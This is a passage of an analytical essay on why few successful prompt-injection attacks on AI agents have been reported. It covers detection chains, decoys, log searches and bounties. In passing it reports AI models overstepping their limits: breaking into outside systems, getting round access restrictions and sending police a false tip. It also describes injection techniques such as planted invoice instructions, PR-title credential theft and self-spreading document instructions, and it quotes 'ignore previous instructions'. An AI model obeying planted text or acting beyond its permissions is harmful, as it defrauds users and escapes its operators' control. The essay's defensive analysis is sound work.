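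That market has since developed. In 2021 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, called the level of Mac malware unacceptable, according to Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*. He was defending the iPhone's tighter restrictions, so he had a reason to stress the contrast. Wardle (2026), in *The Mac Malware of 2025*, found that programs for stealing passwords and other data were the most common new type, and that most of their developers sell them to other criminals, who spread them. Microsoft has seen campaigns of this kind against Macs since late 2025. O'Donnell was right that a larger market share would attract criminals, but his model couldn't predict when, and the change took well over a decade.

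### Waiting for email agents to become common

O'Donnell's reasoning also works for mailboxes. Let f now be the share of mailboxes in which an agent acts on invoices. In the earlier example of the fraudster, a planted instruction worked on 5% of agents and a fake invoice fooled 0.2% of people. If the gains are equal, agents become the better target when

f × 5% > (1 − f) × 0.2%,

which happens when f reaches 3.8%. In that example, agents handled the invoices at only 1% of firms. If the success rate against agents fell to 0.5%, the threshold would rise to 29%. Robustness can prolong a quiet period, but fragile agents can have one too if there are few enough of them.

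O'Donnell assumes that all targets are worth the same and that attackers must choose which kind to attack, and neither assumption fits agents well. In Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*, O'Donnell himself warned that his model might not work for phones, because a hijacked phone and a hijacked PC have different values. Likewise, an agent that can pay suppliers is worth far more than one that sorts newsletters. Windows malware generally doesn't run on a Mac, so its writers have to choose a target, but the fraudster can target people and agents with the same invoice. Criminals may therefore begin attacking agents well before f reaches 3.8%.

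The invoice fraud campaign aimed at email agents came in October 2026, five months after Bertiger and Wescott forecast that there would be few real attacks until such agents were common. The campaign fits their forecast if adoption had grown a great deal by then, but they didn't say what level of adoption would count as common, and there is no good count of email agents for either month. The campaign could equally be an early attempt that took the attackers almost no effort to add.

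Proofpoint had already found criminals advertising tools for such attacks. Similarly, a kit for making web pages that steal Mac users' passwords went on sale in spring 2011, about 11 months before Flashback ended the Mac's quiet period. Flashback itself, however, used a flaw in Java.

### Windows 95

Steve Newman's 2025 essay for Second Thoughts compares AI agents to Windows 95. Any program on Windows 95 could change any file, and Microsoft couldn't remove that freedom without breaking thousands of programs that relied on it. Antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time. When they began looking for program files that had grown longer, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused gaps inside files, and by one estimate it infected 60 million computers. Microsoft eventually moved its users to a different operating system, which took until the 2000s.

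Newman argues that agents, like Windows 95, are useful because they can do almost anything with whatever they can reach. He wasn't surprised by the lack of attacks. Viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years after personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s. He expected the "attack-free grace period" for agents to be shorter.

Newman concedes some differences. Developers now have decades of experience with viruses and spam, and they respond faster, but attackers can also produce new variants faster. He thinks the most important difference makes agents worse off, because computer scientists in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, whereas nobody knows how to secure a general-purpose agent without restricting what it can do.

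The comparison is weaker in two other ways. Windows 95 didn't resist malicious programs, while a model can ignore planted instructions, and developers have trained some models to ignore them much more often. A developer can also replace a hosted model for all its users at once, without waiting years for them to buy a new system. The comparison is a good reason not to be reassured by a quiet start, but it doesn't predict when the quiet period will end, so it can't show that agents are fragile now.

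### Getting used to the risk

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, but those shuttles had landed safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for what happened at NASA. When people depart from a safety rule and nothing goes wrong, the departure gradually becomes normal practice, because each uneventful flight makes the risk seem acceptable.

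Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, describes how Johann Rehberger applies this idea to AI companies, which drop human checks as their agents keep acting on untrusted text without mishap. Anthropic's approval figures are consistent with this. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. The testers who refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on may also have relaxed because nothing had gone wrong. Neither finding proves that safe outcomes caused the change, because people also skip checks when they are tired or busy. Dropping a human check is also not always a mistake, since auto mode caught far more than the testers did.

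If Rehberger is right, premise 4 undermines itself. People respond to a year without observed exploits by giving agents more powers and less supervision. These changes make the agents more valuable to attack and end the conditions that kept the year quiet.

One objection is that warnings of disaster keep failing to come true. Willison gave no date in his remark to *The Economist*, but in January 2026 his *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) forecast a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. The podcast's notes, *Predictions 2026*, link the forecast to Rehberger's essay. In May Willison (2026) wrote that such a disaster still hadn't happened, even though he had covered the Cline compromise in March. In August he said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year.

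No known attack on a coding agent had reached that scale by early December, so his forecast will probably turn out wrong, as he hoped. Because the forecast has a date, its failure would be evidence against his view. Someone who put the chance of a disaster in 2026 at 50% if agents were fragile and 5% if they were robust should treat a year without one as favouring robustness by 0.95/0.5, or about 2 to 1.

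Mac users had heard similar warnings. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (May 2011) described Gruber's list, titled "Wolf!", of predictions of widespread Mac malware going back to 2004, none of which had come true. The article leaned towards the sceptics, and its writer ran no antivirus software. The Flashback malware arrived the next spring, and Gruber admitted that "epidemic" was the right word for it. Seven years of failed forecasts were good evidence that the forecasters couldn't time an outbreak, but this was poor evidence about how well a Mac would resist one. People remember this example because an outbreak did eventually happen.

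### One attack, many copies

The Flashback malware quickly infected hundreds of thousands of Macs because they all had the same flaw in Java, which Apple fixed 48 days after Oracle did. Agents are at least as uniform, since millions may run the same model behind the same safeguards.

As an invented example, suppose there are a million such agents and attackers hijack an average of 1,000 a month. If each hijacking happens independently, a year with no hijackings is practically impossible. Suppose instead that each month there is a 1% chance that someone finds a text that hijacks 100,000 agents, and that there are no other hijackings. The average is still 1,000 a month, but the chance of a year with no hijackings is 0.99¹², or about 89%.

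In the second case, dividing incidents by the number of agents is misleadingly reassuring. A year's record contains only 12 independent trials, one for each month, however many agents there are. After a year without incidents, the monthly chance of such an attack could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 months without incidents. Deploying ten times as many agents wouldn't shorten that wait, and an attack would then affect ten times as many of them.

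Attacks carry over between models, at least from strong ones to weaker ones. For Anthropic's article on auto mode, the testing company Trajectory Labs developed attacks in 72 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.7, then ran each ten times on other models. None of the attempts worked on the three newer Claude models in auto mode, and 0.09% worked without it. The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% of the time with its automatic reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the test, which left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

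A shared safeguard can also fail for everyone who relies on it at once. Later in August, Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 that he said got past auto mode 80% of the time. The agent downloaded an archive and ran ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive. Willison noted, after a reader's correction, that this wasn't a classic prompt injection because the model never obeyed a planted instruction. But the attack showed a weakness in a check that had just become the default for many people.

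Human approval fails less uniformly. If 50 users each independently had the testers' 13.6% chance of refusing a dangerous command, the chance that all 50 would approve it would be below 0.1%, and one refusal might be enough to alert others. Auto mode protects each user far better on average, but users may never see a command that it wrongly allows.

An attacker still has to put the text in front of many agents, which some companies can already do. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that Alibaba Cloud, as part of its anti-abuse measures, had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and operating instructions, and that the company would stop. Someone who broke into a widely used service could send agents worse requests in the same way.

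An attack could also spread from one document to another without further action by the attacker. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into the document it was helping to write. Anyone who later used that document as source material with Copilot could pass the instructions on again. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before he published, but Willison reported that it still had not fixed the whole class of attack.

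Developers try to prevent this by training models on known attacks, but this helps less than it seems to if nearly all the attacks are alike. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may amount to one attack repeated many times. Constantin likewise traced the four successful attacks on agents in July to a single flaw.

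A developer with central control over its agents could keep an attack short, because once it learns of a text that hijacks them, it can block that text for every user within hours. The number of agents the attacker hijacks then depends on how soon somebody notices the attack.

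## What defenders can and cannot see

The argument's third premise is that if attacks had succeeded, a good share of the successes would have become known. The earlier calculations treated that share, the detection probability d, as a single number. In practice, detection depends on several people and systems, and a failure by any of them can keep a hijacked agent from becoming an observed exploit.

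### From a hijacking to a public report

Five things normally have to happen before a successful attack becomes public. The agent's software logs what the agent read and did, somebody looks at the log, and that person recognises that planted text caused the action. The victim then reports the case to someone who tracks such attacks, such as the agent's developer, and someone publishes it. The probability that all five happen, d, is the product of the probabilities of each step given that the earlier ones have happened.

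The values in this table are invented to show how the steps combine.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Cases left out of 1,000 hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| The software logs the action | 60% | 600 |
| Somebody looks | 30% | 180 |
| They recognise the cause as injection | 40% | 72 |
| The victim reports it | 50% | 36 |
| Someone publishes the report | 50% | 18 |

None of these chances is tiny, but multiplied together they put d, the chance that a successful attack is publicly reported, at 1.8%. If fragile agents obeyed 5% of 1,000 attempts, they would produce an average of 0.9 public reports, with a 41% chance of none. Seeing no reports would therefore be only 2.4 times as likely if agents were robust as if they were fragile. Even if every step had an 80% chance, about two-thirds of successful attacks would go unreported.

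The steps with the lowest values leave the most room for improvement. Perfect logging would raise d from 1.8% to 3%, and looking at every log would raise it to 6%. Marta's case would probably drop out at the second step, because she had no reason to open her assistant's log. If she had opened it and found the pale sentence, the case could still have dropped out at the fourth step, because she told only her bank.

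Bargury used a public archive of GitHub activity to work out how the attacker had got into Cline, without a report from anyone who had downloaded the tampered package. Attacks that leave public traces therefore have a higher d than the table suggests, but an attack on a private mailbox leaves none.

### Eleven overlooked attacks

There are no good measurements of these five values for agents. For ordinary software, researchers have searched stored records for attacks that nobody noticed at the time. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) did this for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has publicly disclosed it. Antivirus programs usually miss these attacks because nobody has written a signature for the malware yet.

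Bilge and Dumitras started with publicly disclosed flaws in Windows software and the signatures that the security firm Symantec had later written to detect malware exploiting them. They took from Symantec's antivirus records the digital fingerprint of each file those signatures had caught. They then looked for the same fingerprints in a separate record of every program that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008, whether or not anyone had thought it suspicious at the time. If a malicious file appeared there before the flaw it exploited became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

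"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of zero-day attacks, found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Only 7 of them (39%) had previously been reported as used in this way. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest for 30 months. A flaw counted as recognised if analysts had spotted even one attack on it, so the share of individual attacks they recognised was probably far lower.

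The search also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's own analysts had reported, so it caught no more than about a quarter of the known ones. Some of the missed attacks came through websites, which the antivirus records didn't cover. Others used malware that changes its code, and therefore its fingerprint, with each copy. Still others hid in PDFs and Word files, which the download record left out. Attacks on a handful of organisations may never have reached any of the 11 million computers. And because Bilge and Dumitras began with a list of published flaws, they couldn't have found an attack on a flaw that was still secret.

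The study describes its durations as lower bounds because its records begin in February 2008, so an attack that started earlier would look shorter than it was. For the eight flaws disclosed in 2010 and 2011, when the records went back further, seven of the attacks had lasted about 16 months or more. But the method can also overstate a duration, because it dated each attack from the earliest file in a malware family, and the first members of a family may not have used the flaw yet. A file's presence on a computer shows only that an attack occurred, not that it succeeded in infecting the computer.

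### Looking back for Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message with a false length, and the server would include up to 64 kilobytes of its own memory in the reply, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. The flawed version came out on March 14, 2012, and the public learned of the flaw on April 7, 2014. Someone may have exploited it during those two years.

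Most site owners couldn't tell whether attackers had used Heartbleed against them, because few had kept copies of their network traffic. Dark Reading's *Debugging The Myths Of Heartbleed* explains that those copies would show what had happened, whereas an attacked server was unlikely to hold any evidence.

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, searched saved traffic from a national laboratory, a scientific computing centre, a research institute and a decoy server on Amazon's cloud. They found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed before its disclosure. The first attempt came less than 22 hours afterwards, and by the end of April they had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines. About two-thirds of the attempts came from two services that test websites for the flaw. These later attempts show that the detector could recognise an attack.

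But the recordings had large gaps. The laboratory had traffic from parts of 2012, 2013 and 2014, the decoy's recordings began in November 2013, and the other two networks' covered only the last weeks or months before disclosure. Together they cover at most 235 of the 754 days before disclosure, or 31%, often on a single network. Durumeric and colleagues conclude only that nobody who knew of Heartbleed was scanning the internet widely for vulnerable servers during those periods. If an intelligence service had used it against one chosen bank, even complete recordings from these four networks would have shown no sign of the attack.

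In the week Heartbleed was disclosed, the digital rights group EFF examined two logs that seemed to show Heartbleed attacks from months earlier. It thought the first was probably a false alarm caused by a researcher's scanning software, but found the second "much more troubling".

This search found no early Heartbleed attacks, which is good evidence against mass attacks in the recorded periods but almost no evidence about targeted ones. The same applies to attacks on agents. Some security company will probably receive a copy of a planted invoice if a fraudster sends it to 10,000 firms, but probably not if he sends it only to Marta.

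### Why a hijacked agent is hard to spot

Both searches looked for something definite, either a file with a known fingerprint or a message with a false length, but a planted instruction has no fixed form. Khodayari and colleagues searched the web for a list of phrases because they judged machine-learning detectors too expensive to run on more than a billion pages. A company that searched its agents' logs for "ignore previous instructions" would likewise find familiar wordings but miss an invoice that simply announced a change of bank.

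The agent's actions don't stand out either. Security staff often catch intruders because a login comes from an unfamiliar place or an unknown program starts running. But Marta's assistant is already logged in to her accounts with her permission, and it edits suppliers' details every week. In the records, the fraudulent change looks like one she might have asked for.

A user may see nothing wrong during an attack. In *The Memory Heist* (July 2026), the developer Paul showed a conversation with Claude that looked ordinary, but by the end Claude had sent his name, his employer and the answers to his security questions to an outside server. Competitors in the Gray Swan contest usually had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply, and they did so thousands of times.

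To recognise an injection, an investigator needs to see what the agent read just before it acted. That usually requires the full transcript, which few people have. Marta sees the assistant's summary, her email provider has the PDF, and her bank has a record of the payment. Only the company that runs the assistant, and perhaps the model's developer, might have a record that connects all three.

Having transcripts doesn't guarantee that defenders will find incidents quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been running with internet access by mistake, and the incidents involved no prompt injection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a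 fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test the search well. A search that finds only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four.

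A search for hijacked agents would be harder. Web addresses were a useful filter in tests that were supposed to be offline, but nearly every transcript from a browsing agent contains them. The transcripts already searched also came from Anthropic's own tests, training and research, so the company could read them freely. Customers' transcripts contain their email and business files. Some customers have contracts under which the provider doesn't keep transcripts, and others would object to a wide search, even one meant to protect them. Stronger privacy can therefore lower d.

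### A false tip to the police

Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows how long an agent's unwanted action can go unnoticed. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. In an automated test, Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade creating accounts, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms. Nobody had planted any instructions on the page, so the case isn't evidence of how well agents resist injection.

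Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic told the police on October 7. Anthropic published its own account two days later, 83 days after the model sent the tip.

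The police had a copy of the tip from the start. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it among the website's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic had told them about it. They called the delay "unacceptable". The logging worked on both sides, and most of the delay came at the second of the five steps, because nobody looked.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and it gives less detail than it otherwise would. These reasons are sensible,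 but the missing information makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's assessment or look for similar cases in their own records.

Delays in discovering attacks make a recent lack of reports less informative. If every successful attack came to light after exactly 83 days, a year without reports would rule out successful attacks only in the first 282 days. With a delay of 312 days, the average in Bilge and Dumitras's study, it would rule them out only in the first 53 days. An agent released in the autumn of 2026 could have no reported attacks in December simply because nobody had discovered the first one yet.

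### Bounties without advisories

A company that fixes a software flaw normally publishes an advisory, and the flaw often gets a CVE number. This tells customers to update and to check whether anyone has already attacked them. In April 2026 several outlets reported that Anthropic, Google and GitHub had paid rewards for reports of prompt injection flaws without publishing advisories or assigning CVE numbers.

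The reports all trace back to one researcher, the security engineer Aonan Guan, so they count as one finding. His *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) describes attacks on three agents that work on code stored on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* names Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University as his collaborators. The researchers wrote instructions in places where outside contributors can post, such as the title of a proposed code change. The agents read the text as part of their job and leaked the project's access keys. Both the instructions and the stolen keys passed through GitHub. The Cline attacker had got in through similar text a few months earlier.

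The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports rewards of $100 from Anthropic and $500 from GitHub but gives no figure for Google. Guan told The Register that he knew some users had set their systems to keep using a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, he said, "those users may never know they are vulnerable", or that someone is attacking them.

These tools had versions that users could update, which weakens the argument a vendor might make that a CVE suits a defect in one version of a program better than a general weakness of language models. That argument is more reasonable for a hosted chatbot, which the developer can change for everyone at once. Injection flaws can also receive CVEs, since Microsoft had given one to a 2025 flaw that let a crafted email extract data from its 365 Copilot assistant.

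A vendor has a better reason for silence when it has fixed a flaw for most users and hopes to protect the rest. Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on zero-day flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure. Part of that increase may come from counting downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, but attackers clearly do read advisories. However, silence also leaves users without the fix with no reason to search their logs, which makes the second and third steps less likely.

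Missing CVEs distort the statistics too. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities and EPSS both cover only flaws with a CVE number. Guan's technique had no CVE number of its own, so neither would have a separate entry for it even if criminals had used it before the fix. The lack of an entry is therefore not evidence that they didn't use it.

Sometimes a vendor doesn't accept that there is a flaw. In August, Rehberger showed that a web page could lead Claude Code to run an attacker's code. Anthropic replied that the tool was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). Users may reasonably disagree, but a vendor that sees no flaw has no reason to issue an advisory.

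### Who has to report an attack

Several laws require companies to report security incidents, but the deadlines generally start when a company learns of the incident. The EU's 2016 data protection law gives companies 72 hours after they become aware of a personal data breach. US rules adopted in 2023 give listed companies four business days after they decide that a cyber incident matters to investors. California's 2025 frontier AI law gives developers 15 days after they discover a "critical safety incident", a category that mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. These rules can speed up the last two steps in the chain, but they do little about the first three.

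Reporting rules also depend mainly on the harm done. A company that lost customers' data to a hijacked agent might have to tell a regulator about the breach, but it might not know, or say publicly, that planted text had caused it. A small firm like Marta's, which lost £1,800 of its own money, would usually have no duty to report it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 comes closer, because it concerns the flaw itself. It requires manufacturers, from September 2026, to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. The Act was written mainly for products that people buy or install, so it is less clear how it applies to hosted agents. The first warnings go to the authorities, so the public may not see them.

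The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are public databases that draw largely on news coverage, so a case usually has to pass all five steps before it appears in them.

### Victims who complain

One objection is that if criminals were emptying bank accounts through AI agents on a large scale, victims would have complained and somebody would have noticed by now. The objection is a good one, and the invented figures above support it. If each victim independently has a 1.8% chance of producing a public report, a campaign with 39 victims has about an even chance of coming to light, and one with 165 has a 95% chance. The first report may also prompt the other victims to check their logs.

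Large losses also receive more attention. A company that loses £5 million will hire investigators, and its bank and insurer will want to know how it happened. If this attention raised the chance of each step to 90%, d would be 59%. Willison said in 2025 that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection, and the public record can support that kind of claim fairly well.

But victims complain about the loss, often without knowing the cause. The 165 victims may all make the same mistake, such as concluding that someone had stolen a password, in which case their chances aren't independent. The objection is also weaker for other kinds of harm. People eventually notice missing money, but they may not notice that an agent has copied their mailbox, because every message is still there. When a marketplace's agent pays too large a refund, the loss looks like a routine decision.

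Large attacks aren't always detected quickly either. By Bilge and Dumitras's count, the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 computers over more than two months before anyone detected it. Most attacks in their study were far smaller, and 15 of the 18 flaws were used against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. An attacker who wants to keep using a flaw has good reason to choose a few valuable targets, copy their data and leave everything in place.

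## How to tell the explanations apart

Robustness, low incentive, limited deployment and poor detection all predict few known exploits, but they differ in what else they predict. This table shows what to expect if each one is the main reason so few exploits are known. Where cells in a row share a letter, those explanations make the same prediction, so the row can't help tell them apart.

| What to look at | Robustness | Low incentive | Limited deployment | Poor detection |
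|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Many (A) | Few (B) | Few (B) | Many (A) |
| Skill of attempts | Some high (A) | Mostly low (B) | Mostly low (B) | Some high (A) |
| Confirmed successes | Few (A) | Few (A) | Few (A) | Few (A) |
| If a hijacked agent becomes worth more | More attempts, hardly any more successes | More attempts and more successes | Little change until more agents are in use | More successes, most of them still unnoticed |
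| A later search of full logs | Many failures, few successes | Few attempts (A) | Few attempts (A) | Many successes that nobody had noticed |

Many attempted attacks suggest robustness or poor detection, while few suggest low incentive or limited deployment. Searching full logs for missed exploits can then separate robustness from poor detection. Low incentive and limited deployment are harder to tell apart. Dividing attempts by the number of agents helps, because each agent might still be attacked at a normal rate when deployment is limited. But criminals may also ignore a product entirely because it has few users, so a low rate per agent could have either cause.

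If robust agents have deterred attackers, attempts will be few and crude, just as they would be if attackers had little incentive. Only a rise in payoffs would then distinguish robustness from low incentive.

### Failed and blocked attacks

A developer can start with its own records. Besides successful attacks, it should count the planted texts that a filter removed before the agent read them, those the agent read and ignored, and those the agent obeyed until a safeguard stopped it. The AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder belongs in the last group.

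Suppose two developers each report a year without a successful hijacking. The first logged six attempts, so it has learned almost nothing. The second logged 4,000, of which its agent ignored 3,900 and its safeguards stopped the other 100. It has learned that its agent obeys 2.5% of attempts. By the rule of three, its safeguards could still miss up to 3% of the attempts that the agent obeys.

These counts include only attacks that somebody or something recognised, so they can't show how many went unnoticed.

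### Decoys

A decoy has no real users, so almost anyone who contacts it is scanning for targets or attacking. Researchers can record every contact without relying on a victim to notice it. Several groups have put decoy AI systems on the internet since 2025.

GreyNoise, a firm that monitors internet scanning, set up three decoy servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. One was open to anyone, one required a key, and one imitated a developer's machine with a key left exposed. Scanners found all three within days, but no attack specific to MCP followed. GreyNoise treated the absence of such attacks as a baseline for spotting later changes. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025) took it as a sign that the AI security market was immature, and noted that the firm hadn't tried publishing a server's code on GitHub as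 bait.

By the following summer, attackers were exploiting such servers. OffSeq summarises an experiment from May to July 2026 in which about 1,000 sources reached an open MCP decoy and 24 exploited it. They used its tools 39 times in May and 877 times by mid-July. The two experiments suggest that attackers' interest increased, but the decoys were different, so the results don't give a growth rate.

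In *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. The decoys returned prepared answers instead of running a model. In 84 days they received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses, and 79% of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its software version. A few attackers tried to install cryptocurrency miners. One tried to change a model's template so that every later user's prompt would include an instruction to send that user's data to an outside address, but the address was a placeholder, which suggests a test.

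In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) ran a single server that imitated 14 AI services for eight weeks, also without a model. The server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of the addresses sent only one. The most serious attack came from three addresses, which sent 601 requests carrying a program that steals cloud passwords and keys. The program relied on a feature that runs commands, so the attackers didn't need to persuade a model of anything. Hammouchi and Lenzini say one server can't support claims about attackers in general.

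Two other studies did find prompt injection. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who instructed exposed agent systems to contact an address the attackers controlled. A contact confirmed that the agent had run the command, and successful attackers then installed cryptocurrency miners. Wiz didn't capture the prompts and reconstructed them from the commands that ran, so some of those commands may have got in through ordinary software flaws rather than prompt injection.

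Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *Caught in the Wild*, imitated the control server of Clawdbot, the agent software later renamed OpenClaw. Some visitors tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the model and attacked the server. Fogel and Cohen judged skill by comparing the requests with Clawdbot's source code, and concluded that the attackers had read it. But some of the requests called a command that Clawdbot doesn't have and seemed to come from an attack on another product.

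These results fit the low-incentive explanation better than the robustness one. Attackers clearly want what AI systems hold, but most are after keys and computing power, which they can often get through ordinary flaws. Techzine reported on a criminal operation that exploits exposed AI services for profit. But the studies are poor evidence about indirect injection, because they mainly record people contacting a server directly. None describes an attacker planting text in an email for a decoy agent to read.

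Researchers could use decoy mailboxes to estimate the number of attempts without relying on anyone's complaints. Suppose they set up 200 mailboxes for invented small firms, each with an agent that reads invoices and keeps a list of suppliers, and four invoices planted by attackers arrive over a year. If a million real mailboxes resemble these, they should receive about 20,000 such invoices a year, though with only four cases, anything from about 5,000 to 51,000 is plausible. Even if none arrived, the rule of three would put the upper limit at about 15,000 a year across the million mailboxes. A precise estimate would therefore need a lot of mailboxes.

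### False credentials and decoy tools

Developers can also plant bait inside real systems. A false access key has no legitimate use, so if someone tries it, the owner knows the key has leaked. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the blogger hrbrmstr describes leaving such keys in files that thieves commonly look for. In six days an attacker took 53 of them and tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of taking it. Hammouchi and Lenzini also planted false keys, but nobody used them. They explain that a passive decoy can detect the use of stolen keys only once its own keys are in circulation.

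hrbrmstr attributes all 53 thefts to one operator running one script, so they are much weaker evidence about the number of criminals than they look. A used key also doesn't show how it leaked. To test for hijacking, a developer should give each agent a different false key and store it where only that agent can read it. This would have done nothing for Marta, since her fraudster wanted to change a number, not steal one.

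*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that adds false tools, with names such as "admin_shell", to the agent's tool list. It treats any call to one as a confirmed injection, on the assumption that no innocent request would lead to such a call. This assumption is too strong, because a user might ask for administrator access or the model might choose the wrong tool. The detector also misses any attack that uses only the agent's normal tools.

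Decoys work only if attackers mistake them for real systems. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an automated hacking agent recognised 19% of open-source decoys unaided, but 97% when given a prompt describing what to look for. In *Calibrated Bait* (2026), the economist Gans shows that when checking for decoys becomes easier, attackers may trigger fewer of them without attacking fewer real systems. A drop in alerts could then be mistaken for declining interest or better security.

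It is also hard to make a decoy both convincing and safe. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* warns that attackers can use a permissive decoy against other people, while an obviously fake one teaches researchers almost nothing. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes such misuse by an intruder who set up an autonomous hacking agent on a decoy.

### Searching old logs

When somebody discovers a new attack, developers can search their old logs for it, as in the searches for Heartbleed and earlier zero-day attacks. This is the most direct test of whether poor detection explains a clean record.

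Such searches are useful because detection rules usually arrive late. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 software flaws with public exploit code. Only 37 received a rule in three widely used collections, and for 33 of those the exploit came first, by a median of 22 days. An attack in that gap may raise no alarm but still leave a trace. Shoaib and colleagues built a program that turns exploit code into rules for searching a web service's existing logs. For 12 of the 45 flaws, the rule matched something specific to the exploit. A match on one of the other rules is weaker evidence because it may show only that someone visited the vulnerable page.

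Developers of AI agents could do the same with each newly published injection, and they should search for its effects as well as its wording. In Marta's case, a useful rule would find every supplier's account number that changed soon after the agent read an attachment containing the new number. This would work whatever the fraudster had written, but it would also flag suppliers who really had changed banks, so somebody would have to phone each flagged supplier to check.

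All of this depends on keeping the original material. Hammouchi and Lenzini stored the full text of every request, so they could later scan the whole collection for encoded programs without relying on the alerts raised at the time. A developer that keeps only alerts can't later search for attacks that didn't trigger one. Before treating an empty search as reassuring, the developer should add some known attacks to the archive and see how many the search finds.

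### Different payoffs and bounty prices

Comparing similar agents with different powers can show whether attackers' incentives matter. Suppose a shop uses the same model and safeguards for two agents, one that answers questions and one that grants refunds of up to £500. Each reads 100,000 messages in a year. The logs show 20 attempted attacks on the first and 400 on the second, none of them successful.

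The difference suggests that attackers respond to payoffs, and that the question-answering agent went a year without an observed exploit mainly because attackers had little to gain from it. The 400 failed attempts are evidence of robustness. If they were all different and the shop would have noticed any success, they put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.75%.

The comparison is fair only if the two agents differ in little else. A company may protect its refund agent better, or watch it more closely and so notice more attacks. The company should also observe both agents for the same length of time. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) applies this rule to software flaws by excluding any that had not been public for the whole observation period, because newer flaws would otherwise look safer just because they had been exposed for less time. Researchers running decoys could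 go further by randomly choosing which ones advertise the power to make payments.

Bounties test more directly whether attackers lacked an incentive, because they create a payoff. A modest reward should produce successes quickly if agents are fragile and attackers had no reason to try. If agents are robust, a developer may have to keep raising the reward, and the amount that finally produces a success is a rough measure of difficulty. The Gray Swan competition paid less than $5 in prizes per successful attack, while nobody claimed Irarrázaval's bounty in 6,000 attempts.

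Most existing bounty prices don't measure this. Anthropic's $100 and GitHub's $500 for Guan's reports show what those companies chose to pay, not the lowest price at which he would have looked for the flaws. Some products have no bounty programme, and OpenClaw had none as of February, according to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026). An unclaimed reward is also weak evidence if few skilled people knew about it, or if a criminal could earn more by keeping the attack secret.

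### Estimating what two detectors missed

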